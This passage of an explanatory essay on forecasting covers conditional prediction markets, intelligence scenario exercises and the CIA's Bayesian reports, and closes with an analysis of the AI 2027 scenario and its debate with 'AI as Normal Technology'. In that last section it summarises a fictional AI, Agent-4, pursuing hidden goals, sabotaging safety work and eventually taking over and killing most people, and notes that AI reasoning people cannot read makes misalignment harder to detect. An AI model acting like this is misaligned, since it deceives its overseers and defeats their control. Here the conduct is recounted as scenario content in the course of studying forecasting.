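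Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem if low prices lead to cancellation. Payouts never depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so traders who disagree only about those cases will bid the same. A commenter objected that the distortion mainly affects options that the market is unlikely to choose. If so, the market might still pick the best option even if the other prices were wrong. That might be enough for a board choosing a chief executive, but a forecast tree needs accurate probabilities on both branches.

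In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* proposed adding a second layer of markets, in which people bet today on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In the treaty example, traders will know by then whether danger is visible. If it is, the conditional prices will be 20 and 30 cents, and if it isn't, they will be 3 and 5 cents. Today's bets on those prices should average 8.1 and 12.5 cents, which gives the effect we wanted. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, acknowledged that this fails if something still hidden from traders influences both the decision and the outcome. Secret evidence held by officials would cause this problem.

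Randomized decisions have the strongest theoretical support. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that traders have a reason to be truthful if the decision maker commits to choosing at random, with some chance of picking each option, and adjusts the payments for how unlikely the choice was. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, suggests a simple version in which the decision maker chooses at random and settles the bets in 0.1% of cases. In the rest, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker can use the prices freely.

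A sponsor who wanted to offer traders $10,000 in expected rewards would have to put up $10 million, but according to the post, an insurer could supply the money for little more than $10,000. Some commenters doubted that anyone would tie up that much money for so small a fee. Another commenter suggested running 1,000 markets with the same funds, since only one of them would settle. But the method works only if the decision maker agrees to it, and governments are very unlikely to let a lottery decide whether they sign an AI treaty.

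Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, proposes a less disruptive lottery that would randomly reject about 5% of the changes a futarchy would otherwise adopt. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to be conditional on the rejection being random. The treaty example suggests that they would. If chance blocked 5% of treaties, the price of a catastrophe in a market covering all cases without a treaty would rise only from 7.2 to 7.6 cents. In a market that counted only the randomly blocked treaties, the price would be 24 cents. The price when the treaty goes ahead is 16 cents, so comparing these two prices correctly shows that the treaty lowers the risk in futures where governments want to sign it.

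### Unlikely branches and distant payoffs

However, a randomly blocked treaty would have a probability of only about 1.6%, and few people want to research a bet that will almost certainly be refunded. The incentive is even weaker for forecaster A's red flag, the seizure of nuclear weapons. A gives it a 0.1% chance of happening and a 90% chance of leading to a catastrophe if it does. At a conditional price of 50 cents, A expects to gain 40 cents if the seizure happens, but only 0.04 cents on average when the likely refund is included. The same 50 cents would earn more than 8 cents in a bank at 4% interest by the end of 2030.

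Sun and colleagues' system reduces this cost by letting traders back several bets with the same money. If a trader bets on U under several conditions that can't all occur, the system sets aside only enough to cover the trader's largest possible loss. This helps people who make many bets, but it doesn't make betting on an unlikely branch more profitable.

People bet large sums on prediction markets, but mostly on subjects other than AI. Astral Codex Ten reported that in January 2026, sports made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, two large real-money platforms. Alexander listed the questions that he thought important disagreements depended on, including whether AI would be misaligned, and noted that many were distant, conditional or hard to resolve.

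Long time horizons are a problem even for unconditional markets. At 4% interest, a dollar that is certain to arrive at the end of 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2100 costs 3 cents. A trader certain that no catastrophe would happen could bet 97 cents against it and collect $1 in 74 years, a return of about 0.04% a year. Almost any other investment would be better, so the price could stay at 3 cents even if every trader thought it was too high. A platform could fix much of this by paying interest on the money it holds, though traders would still need to trust the platform to exist in 2100.

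Nobody could collect on a bet that AI would cause human extinction. A worried trader has no financial reason to buy the contract at any price, and a skeptic who sells it can't lose. The price should therefore be close to zero on both branches of a tree, whatever people believe. A question that would greatly change traders' beliefs could then appear to have no value of information. Survivors of a smaller catastrophe could collect, but the money might not be very useful to them.

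### Markets that settle themselves

One response is to pay people without waiting for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which participants take turns to give a probability after seeing all the earlier ones. After each turn, there is a small chance that the market stops. The last person's forecast then stands in for the truth. Anyone who moved the forecast from q to q′ receives a payment proportional to

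r log₂(q′/q) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

where r is the final forecast. Someone who raised the probability of a catastrophe from 2% to 5% would score 0.037 if the final forecast were 6%, and −0.031 if it were 1%.

The last few participants receive a fixed fee instead. Without this rule, someone near the end could profit by misleading the person whose forecast would settle the market. When enough people with independent information forecast after a participant, a false report has little effect on the final forecast, so the participant earns the most by reporting honestly.

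A market like this could fill in both branches of a tree in one afternoon. People could also use it to ask directly about the effect of signing a treaty, which an ordinary market can't settle because nobody observes the outcomes of both signing and not signing. Srinivasan and colleagues list the effects of policies among their intended questions.

But their proof assumes a *common prior*, meaning that everyone would have given the same probabilities before seeing their own evidence. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that truthful reporting in these markets requires this assumption. The assumption doesn't fit debates about AI well, because skeptics and worried experts still disagreed after weeks of exchanging evidence. Suppose a worried expert believes the risk is 25% but expects a skeptic to make the final forecast, at 1%. If the expert can't influence that forecast, the most profitable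 report is 1%. Both would then report 1%, hiding the disagreement that a tree is supposed to reveal.

Participants could also settle on an agreed number and ignore their evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues' rule pays nothing for this, because nobody improves on the previous forecast, but they acknowledge that tests of related methods have been few, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is more doubtful about ordinary markets that settle on their own final price, and compares them to a bubble. It describes one market on scientific replications that researchers settled this way after delays. That market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the review points out that this is no evidence for the method, because the traders had expected the real results to determine their payments.

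### What a price hides

Suppose a perfect market puts the chance of a catastrophe at 18% if a serious AI accident happens. Every trader might believe 18%, or half might believe 30% and the other half 6%. If the price settles at the average belief, it will be 18% in both cases.

Averaging can also make an important question look uninformative. Suppose two equally wealthy groups of traders agree that an event has a 50% chance of happening. One group would put the risk at 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't, and the other would do the reverse. The conditional price would be 20 cents on both branches, so the event would seem irrelevant even though both groups would learn from it. Something similar could happen with explosive economic growth, which would have alarmed some participants in the adversarial collaboration and reassured others. Dai and colleagues use prices to help measure what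 traders as a whole would learn, but calculating a value of discrimination requires separate probabilities from at least two people.

Individual forecasts provide the probabilities needed to compare trees. A month after launching conditional pairs, Metaculus added histograms showing how many people had given each probability on each branch. These would distinguish a group that agrees on 18% from one split between 6% and 30%. But two separate histograms don't show which forecasts came from the same person. An organiser who wants to compare trees has to keep each person's probability for c together with their probabilities for U on both branches. Since polls seem to be about as accurate as markets, collecting forecasts this way may not reduce accuracy much.

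An analyst can recover some of the same information from trading records. In Sun and colleagues' system, the computer stores how much each user would gain or lose in every outcome. The trader in the earlier example stood to gain $110 if c and U both happened and lose $25 if c happened alone. From these two amounts, an analyst could work out that the trader had moved the probability from 10% to 30%. Most outsiders, however, see only the market's prices and trading volumes. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) studies what can be inferred about traders' information from the history of prices and volumes, and finds that in some conditions the answer would remain ambiguous however much data an analyst had.

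Even a complete record of trades shows only what people did, so an organiser would have to ask them what they believe. A trader who stops buying at 30% may think the probability is 30%, or may think it is 60% but be unwilling to risk more money. Someone who never trades on a branch may agree with its price, or may not have thought about it.

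## How well have scenario exercises worked in intelligence analysis?

In a scenario exercise, intelligence analysts write detailed accounts of several possible futures, often without saying how likely each one is. Agencies have relied on these exercises for decades, but there is little evidence on whether they help, and the best-known experiments suggest that they can make forecasts worse.

### From drivers to indicators

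Suppose analysts want to know whether a country that depends on oil will be stable in ten years. They list the *drivers*, meaning the forces likely to shape the answer, and choose two that seem both important and uncertain, such as the price of oil and the loyalty of the army. If each can go either way, there are four combinations, and the analysts write a story for each. Some analysts start from an outcome, such as cheap oil and a mutinous army, and ask what must have happened to produce it. Finally, they list *indicators*, which are observable events that would suggest which future was arriving, such as soldiers being paid late.

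The four combinations form a tree with two nodes and no probabilities. The nodes are also less precisely defined than those in a forecasting tree, since nobody has specified what would count as a disloyal army.

Herman Kahn made the method known in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Kahn was thinking about nuclear war, which had no precedents, and described scenarios as "ersatz experience", a phrase quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). The most famous user of the method is the oil company Shell, whose planners had described a sharp rise in oil prices to managers before one happened in 1973. Shell's success shows that scenarios can help, but not how often they do, because companies whose scenarios missed the important events have little reason to talk about them.

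### Checking Global Trends against events

The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American intelligence agencies, began publishing its *Global Trends* reports in 1997 and released a new edition every four years, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead. According to the foreword to the seventh edition, which looks ahead to 2040, the aim is to give each new administration a framework for planning, not to make a specific prediction.

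People have compared the older editions with events anyway. Pavgi (2014), in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, looked back at the edition from 2000 and concluded that chaos can "sort of" be predicted. NightWatch, an intelligence newsletter, was much harsher about the first edition. In a column for Townhall (2012), it said it was hard to imagine a trends assessment being more wrong. It complained, among other things, that the report expected every nation's "agenda" to change by 2010 without explaining what an agenda was.

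James Wirtz and Roger George made a more scholarly assessment of Global Trends 2025 and identified several biases that had shaped it. In a passage quoted on the event page for *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), they complain that scholars and practitioners have spent little time on why some long-range estimates succeed and others fail.

Any of these reports would be hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge. A scenario without a probability is also hard to judge because it is only a claim that something could happen. If a report describes four futures and the world comes to resemble parts of two of them, no one can decide whether the report was right.

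The agencies have tried to score their more ordinary estimates. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, describes early reviews that staff called "postmortems" and "validity studies". Marchio's later history, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, explains that the agencies eventually gave these up. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a method for scoring forecasts that analysts expressed in words, even vague ones. In ten products that drew on open sources, the forecasts were reasonably calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the wording implied. Nobody seems to have scored a set of scenarios in the same way.

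### When the futures add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios more directly. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a 20-year study of experts' forecasts. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. The foxes were better forecasters. Consultants were selling scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, so Tetlock wanted to know whether one would make hedgehogs forecast more like foxes.

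He asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The experts gave probabilities for all possible outcomes, worked through increasingly specific scenarios, and gave probabilities again. According to a post on Econlib (2006), their first probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. After the exercise, the average total for Canada was 158%.

Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, this effect was larger for experts on the subject than for other well-informed people, larger for foxes than for hedgehogs, and larger for scenarios of change than for the status quo. The effect also grew as scenarios became more detailed, and support theory predicts this kind of error. The foxes' willingness to take unfamiliar ideas seriously usually made them more accurate, but here it led them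 to believe too many scenarios at once.

An invented example shows why rescaling the answers to 100% doesn't undo the damage:

| Future | Before | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays as it is | 70% | 78% | 49% |
| Quebec stays, with far more autonomy | 15% | 30% | 19% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest holds together | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 5% | 20% | 13% |
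| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

This expert raised every number, including the one for the status quo. But the other three rose by much larger factors, so after rescaling, the probability that Canada stays as it is fell from 70% to 49%. The *Brier score*, a common measure of error, is the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts and what happened. It runs from zero, which is perfect, to two. If Canada stays as it is, the expert's Brier score will be 0.125 for the forecast made before the exercise and 0.34 for the one made after it.

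Tetlock's experts became less accurate because they had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than their total of 158%, which is a mistake whatever happens to Canada. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had come to think secession quite likely may not have been far wrong. LeCompte also describes the evidence on accuracy as limited.

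When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, the hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts. The foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given after the exercise, so it still influenced their forecasts after they had corrected their totals. The one useful effect of scenarios was on memory. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and thinking through how else things might have gone partly corrected this.

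These results matter for conditional trees because building one also involves imagining events. The people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed spent about an hour thinking of developments that would make human extinction more likely. A tree would make a total of 158% obvious, since the branches from each node must add up to 100%. But it wouldn't show whether a vivid story had raised someone's P(U|c), unless that number was inconsistent with their overall forecast. A fox might then respond by raising the overall forecast.

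Training may reduce the problem. For *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to conditions including no training and 45 minutes of either scenario or probability training. Forecasters in the scenario group learned to think of more futures, use decision trees, and avoid overpredicting change or letting their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Over the next several months, the scenario group was more accurate than the untrained forecasters but less accurate than the probability group, which had learned to start from how often similar events had happened.

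Among people working alone, the average Brier score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the untrained and scenario-trained groups both scored 0.40, while the probability-trained group scored 0.36. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year. Their questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for 2040. It also doesn't show whether any benefit came from imagining more futures or from the warnings.

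### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Scenario exercises are a type of *structured analytic technique*, a step-by-step procedure meant to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible answer. CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed another well-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations for a situation, compares every piece of evidence with each of them, and keeps the explanation that the evidence contradicts least.

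For example, if a country moves troops to its border, it might be holding an exercise, trying to frighten its neighbour or preparing to invade. The troop movement fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. If the army also sends large supplies of blood to the border, that counts against an exercise. The method is meant to make analysts look for evidence like this, which counts against an explanation, rather than more evidence that fits the one they already prefer.

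*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found only a few relevant tests of these techniques. In 2000, the Joint Military Intelligence College reported two controlled experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing made them much more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in the other. In 2004, researchers at the MITRE Corporation found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants who weren't intelligence professionals.

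The 2018 study by David Mandel and colleagues, mentioned in the section on conditional probabilities, included a later test with no more encouraging results. Intelligence analysts who had recently learned ACH and used it were better than the others at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent.

Artner and his co-authors also reviewed 63 recent intelligence products to see what structured techniques contributed. Only 18 showed any sign of using one, most often alternative scenarios. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes. The others tended to give a single forecast that assumed current trends would continue, and often left their assumptions unexamined.

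This supports the claim that scenarios broaden analysts' thinking, although the reviewers relied on their own judgment and didn't check whether the papers were accurate. They also found that analysts often left out the steps that would make a scenario easier to test. Five of the 20 papers in one group used alternative scenarios. Most of these five didn't explain where the scenarios came from, and most gave no concrete indicators of which one was becoming more likely.

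### The CIA's experiments with Bayes

In the 1970s the agencies tried methods much closer to a conditional tree. President Nixon had demanded better analysis in 1971, and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted analysts to supply betting odds, because he saw high-level policy as a series of complicated bets. Marchio counts at least a dozen assessments over about four years that used new methods. The most popular method was Bayesian analysis, which updates the probability of a hypothesis as new evidence arrives.

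Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1972 article, gives the rule the CIA's researchers used:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The analysts gave a starting estimate and then supplied only the likelihood ratio (defined in the section on cruxes), which a computer used to update the estimate. Zlotnick thought this division of labour suited analysts, because some psychologists had found that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining many. It also spared analysts from defending their earlier conclusions, since they only had to judge the latest report.

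From 1974 the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method in three series of regular reports. They covered the chances of a major North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes how the reports on the Middle East worked. The analysts chose from four hypotheses, each covering the next 30 days:

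- Syria, Israel and Egypt plan no major hostilities.
- Syria plans to attack Israel.
- Israel plans to attack an Arab state.
- Egypt plans to abandon its disengagement agreement with Israel.

Each analyst began by dividing 100% among the hypotheses, usually putting 70% to 95% on no hostilities. In every round, the analysts sent in any evidence they thought relevant, and a coordinator combined it into one list without their names. Each analyst then worked alone to estimate how probable every item would be under each hypothesis. A formula updated each analyst's probabilities separately, and the report showed the group's central estimate and the range of views.

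In Schweitzer's example, an analyst starts with a 10% probability that Israel is planning to attack Syria, then considers a radio report in which Israel's finance minister described the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the minister would be 99% likely to say this if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely to say it otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24, which raises the probability from 10% to 12%.

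One item like this barely matters, but 11 of them would take the probability to about 54%. Part of the method's appeal was that many small signs could outweigh one dramatic report. The danger was that analysts could count the same evidence more than once. If 11 ministers all complained about the same weak economy, their complaints would be only one piece of evidence. Schweitzer's analysts had instructions to rate only one item from any overlapping group.

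The main difference from a conditional tree is that these analysts judged events after they had happened, while people filling in a tree say in advance what an event would mean. Each analyst had given separate numbers for every item, so Schweitzer could see that what looked like a stubborn difference of opinion was often a disagreement about what particular pieces of evidence meant. He also found that naming analysts on the charts tempted some of them to adjust their answers to get the result they wanted. The office later removed the names and gave analysts a separate chart where they could publish their hunches.

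The CIA also tried *cross-impact analysis*, in which experts judge how one event would change the probabilities of others. This is even closer to filling in a tree. In a book about the agency's quantitative work, Heuer included a chapter on using the method to forecast Rhodesia's future. The CIA's own report called the test highly successful, but the praise Marchio quotes is about how much the country analysts liked the procedure, not how accurate it was.

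### Why the Bayesian reports faded

Schweitzer reported that the method had successfully predicted "non-events". None of the hostilities happened during the periods covered, and the calculations moved towards that answer earlier than the analysts' intuition did. But always predicting peace would have been right too, and Schweitzer acknowledged that the method's predictive value would remain unclear until a war broke out during one of the exercises.

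Zlotnick had foreseen this difficulty. Most situations change little in a week, so researchers would need many trials to collect a few surprises. They could instead replay old crises, but they would have to ignore what they knew about how each one ended.

The early tests also exposed a problem with treating events only as evidence, since an event can also affect the outcome being forecast. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically might reason that such warnings were more likely if missiles were coming, and raise the probability that they were. But Kennedy hoped the warnings would stop the Soviets from sending them. Analysts need to consider both what such an event reveals and how it might change the outcome.

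In another of Zlotnick's examples, a big country threatens a small one for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The troop movement may be weaker evidence of an invasion than it looks, because by then the only believable alternative may be that the big country is applying extreme pressure short of war, and it would move troops for that purpose too. In that case, the likelihood ratio is close to one. A tree can account for this by putting the threats on a branch before the troop movement, so that the forecaster considers what the troops would mean once the threats have happened.

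Practical difficulties did more to end the experiments. Each Middle East report was at least three days old by the time readers received it, which made the method too slow for a crisis. Some analysts needed repeated training to use probabilities sensibly. According to Marchio, the new methods often needed more data than analysts had, and many analysts doubted that the methods were worth the effort. By 1976, participants in a CIA discussion thought that many of the methods had become "showpieces" that went unused.

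A CIA advisory panel reported in 1980 that political analysts knew about quantitative methods but rarely used them, partly because the agency focused so heavily on current news. Nobody was clearly responsible for developing the methods either. Heuer, who had run the division that did some of this work, said decades later that it had been good and interesting but, as far as he could tell, had led to no lasting change. So the agencies dropped the approach without learning whether it could have warned them of a war.

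### What accuracy doesn't measure

Defenders of scenarios can reply that Tetlock tested scenarios for the wrong thing. Artner and his co-authors cite Heuer and another former intelligence officer, Randolph Pherson, who argue that agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they may face, not to predict which one will happen. Artner's team compares the analyst to a football scout, who helps a coach prepare for the other team but doesn't have to say who will win.

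The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 shows why this kind of help could matter. The American agencies failed to give a clear warning. Kissinger thought they had failed less at finding facts than at interpreting them, a view that William Colby, the director of the CIA, repeated to him afterwards. An analyst who has already imagined a surprise attack may recognise the signs of one sooner. A government that has thought about its response beforehand may also lose less time, even if it had considered the attack unlikely.

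A scenario can help officials plan even without an accurate probability. Suppose an evacuation plan would cost $1 million and save $50 million if a war broke out. The plan is worth having if the chance of war is above 2%. If a scenario exercise raises an official's estimate from 5% to 15%, the decision stays the same. But if it raises the estimate from 0.5% to 3%, and 0.5% was right, the government wastes money on the plan. The government also can't prepare for everything, so officials have to choose which futures to plan for.

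A similar problem came up after the 1973 war, when Colby tried unsuccessfully to give the agencies a permanent devil's advocate. One senior intelligence officer asked whether policymakers were simply supposed to worry about the advocate's view, even if the agencies had no reason to think it was correct. The same question applies to a set of scenarios with no probabilities or indicators.

The benefits of scenario exercises remain largely untested. Researchers could test them by giving only some teams an exercise, putting all the teams through a simulated crisis, and measuring which teams noticed the danger first or responded better. Artner's team recommended controlled experiments under realistic conditions because the agencies weren't routinely measuring whether any of their structured techniques improved analysis.

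### Attaching questions to scenarios

Peter Scoblic, an expert on prediction, and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs. They argued that scenarios often give too broad a view to act on, while individual forecasts give one that is too narrow. New America's page on the article describes the aim as reconciling two approaches that people often treat as opposed. Planners would first write several scenarios, then attach to each a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest which scenario was unfolding.

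These questions serve as indicators, but people can forecast the answers and score the forecasts. In slides for the Treasurers Roundtable (2021), Scoblic calls them "signposts" and says each must pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

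As an example of how a cluster could work, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the oil-dependent country's army will mutiny against the government. A signpost might be whether soldiers go unpaid for two months by the end of next year. The analyst thinks this is 60% likely if a mutiny is coming and 15% likely if not, so the overall probability that soldiers go unpaid is 24%. The probability of a mutiny rises to 50% if they go unpaid and falls to about 10.5% if they don't.

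A forecast can be informative even before the question resolves. If well-informed forecasters put the chance of missed pay at 60% instead of 24%, and the analyst accepts their number, the probability of a mutiny becomes

60% × 50% + 40% × 10.5% ≈ 34%

The analyst couldn't simply combine the results of this calculation for ten signposts, because the signposts, like the 11 complaints about Israel's economy, might not be independent. A single drop in oil prices might lead to unpaid soldiers, a falling currency and a missed debt payment.

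Foretell, a public forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the idea into practice. It later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to the initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), staff divided a broad issue into drivers and then into "signals", the specific events or measurements that the crowd was asked to forecast. They then combined the forecasts in a report, a dashboard or an index.

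The initiative's account doesn't report whether this helped anyone recognise the right future earlier or make a better decision. Its staff relied on managers, data analysts and subject experts to judge how the separate forecasts fitted together. The crowd would therefore have supplied the 60% for missed pay, but not the 50% and 10.5% needed to interpret missed pay. Two experts who accepted every forecast in a cluster could still disagree about those two numbers, and the crowd's forecasts wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

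## What do single AI scenarios reveal about disagreement?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed story with dates and forecasts attached, whereas intelligence analysts usually write sets of scenarios. It describes how, by the end of 2027, an American company might build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's chain. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging.

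Also in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two teams have since replied to each other and written a joint statement, so we can check how much the story helped them find where they disagree.

### From automated coding to two endings

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research. By early 2026, these systems make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027, China steals a newer system, which turns a comfortable American lead into a close race. In March, OpenBrain has AI that can do the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply. Algorithmic progress reaches ten times its normal speed in June and about 50 times in September.

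By then the company depends on a system called Agent-4, which has developed goals of its own and plans to build a successor that shares them. Researchers find signs, but no proof, that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. In October, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to continue while the Chinese project is two months behind.

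The story then splits into two endings. If the committee carries on, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December, and AI systems gradually come to run both countries. They build a robot economy that can survive without people, then kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to test the new method, but the method works and humans stay in control.

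The story's supplements forecast computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, and the dates of the main milestones. They date the first milestone, a superhuman coder, by extending a trend measured by METR. The length of the coding tasks that AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. For each later milestone, the supplements estimate how long humans alone would take to reach it, then shorten the estimate to allow for help from AI.

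The story was only partly based on these forecasts. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that the team put its forecasts of computing power and AI goals into the story, but finished those for timelines and takeoff later. Moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team used the later forecasts mostly to explain its reasoning.

### How likely the authors thought it was

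AI 2027 never gave its whole story a probability. It used 2027 because that was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive in its forecasters' view, but their medians were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. A story with one date couldn't show this three-year disagreement. A note added to the website in November 2025 explains the difference between the most likely year and the median.

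Lifland said they tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions. For details, they picked something specific and accepted that it would probably be wrong. He recalled giving about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story.

The extinction in 2030 is an even better example of how a story can mislead readers about what its authors believe. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the probability close to 50%. A reader who found the extinction hard to believe might have thought they disagreed with Lifland when they agreed with him.

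### Two days without a disagreement

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both teams edited. Asterisk published it later that year as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

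Both teams thought strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and that current AI systems shouldn't control nuclear weapons or make decisions for governments.

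Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI 2027 team mainly about the longer term. Someone who had read only "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" would probably have expected them to disagree mostly about 2026 and 2027. But "AI 2027" describes one fast possibility, and Larsen's median was four years later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years, while the AI 2027 team thinks AI will more likely than not automate AI research and become superintelligent within a decade.

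The workshop's failure makes sense, because an event can be a convergent crux only if people disagree about how likely it is. Both teams expected benchmark scores to rise quickly, so high scores won't resolve much of their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor already think an AI can beat experts on a coding benchmark without being able to do a software engineer's job.

The two publications brought the teams together, but it was by talking that they learned how little they disagreed about the next few years. They said they were still working on measurements that could tell their two futures apart early.

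### What the critics attacked

Lifland said *AI 2027* got far more attention than he had expected, most of it positive. Much of the attention went to the date, partly because of the title, and some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast. One reader, commenting on a forum post that linked to *AI 2027*, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Such a bet would test the date without showing which step in the story the reader doubted.

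Among other critics, Peter Johnson pointed out problems with the timeline model, and the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of it. Lifland accepted some of these points, and the team changed the model. An update in July 2025 made its median date for a superhuman coder about a year and a half later, and the team subsequently replaced a graph it had generated incorrectly. The team did not change the dates in the story.

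This argument over the model did uncover a specific disagreement about how much the trend in task length will speed up as AI improves. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), people disagree strongly about this, and different answers produce vastly different dates. It also isn't clear how long a task an AI would have to handle before it could replace a company's programmers. The team now combines this trend with trends in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers.

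Titotal also questioned whether exercises like this were worth doing. Lifland disagreed with almost all of Titotal's arguments on this point and thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of work. If a critic rejects the whole format, the authors learn little about which events the critic expects.

To draw criticism of particular steps, *AI 2027* invited readers to write their own scenarios, branching off wherever the story first seemed to go wrong, and offered prizes for the best. This would have been a good way to find cruxes, because every writer would have had to name the first step they rejected. Some people sent in alternatives, but Lifland found them less exciting than he had hoped and was disappointed that so little work built on the story. He is judging replies to his own work, so he may be undervaluing some of them.

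### What a concrete story can draw out

The best argument for writing a scenario is that it forces people to consider things they would otherwise skip. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) argues that abstract plans are hard to judge because nobody has worked through their tradeoffs in even one possible world. When the team wrote the slowdown ending, they first tried to give the company more than two or three months to solve alignment, but they couldn't find a believable way for governments to allow it. In a forecast tree, people could have put 20% on a node called "long slowdown" without noticing this problem.

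A detailed scenario can also raise questions that someone building a forecast tree might not think to ask. In AI 2027, Agent-3, the system that automates coding, reasons in streams of numbers that people can't read, rather than in English. AI 2027 says in a side note that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, researchers will notice misalignment much more easily and the outlook will be better. This crux has a date, because AI 2027 forecasts the change from English by April 2027. A tree that began with the arrival of AGI and ended with a loss of control could easily have missed it.

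A detailed story can also be wrong in specific ways. In mid-2026 the authors compared theirs with events and estimated that progress was going at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. They also found that "China Wakes Up" had mostly not happened, because the Chinese government didn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects. But their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind looked roughly right. The authors were grading their own work, though other people can check the same claims.

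Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust his forecasts. He calculated that AI would automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the story's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for this milestone had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and recommends a plan in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, open AI research to inspection and delay superintelligence until 2040. It doesn't predict that governments will adopt the plan, but it does predict what would follow if they did. A critic can therefore say either that the deal won't happen or that it wouldn't work. A tree separates these objections by giving one probability for the deal and another for a catastrophe given the deal.

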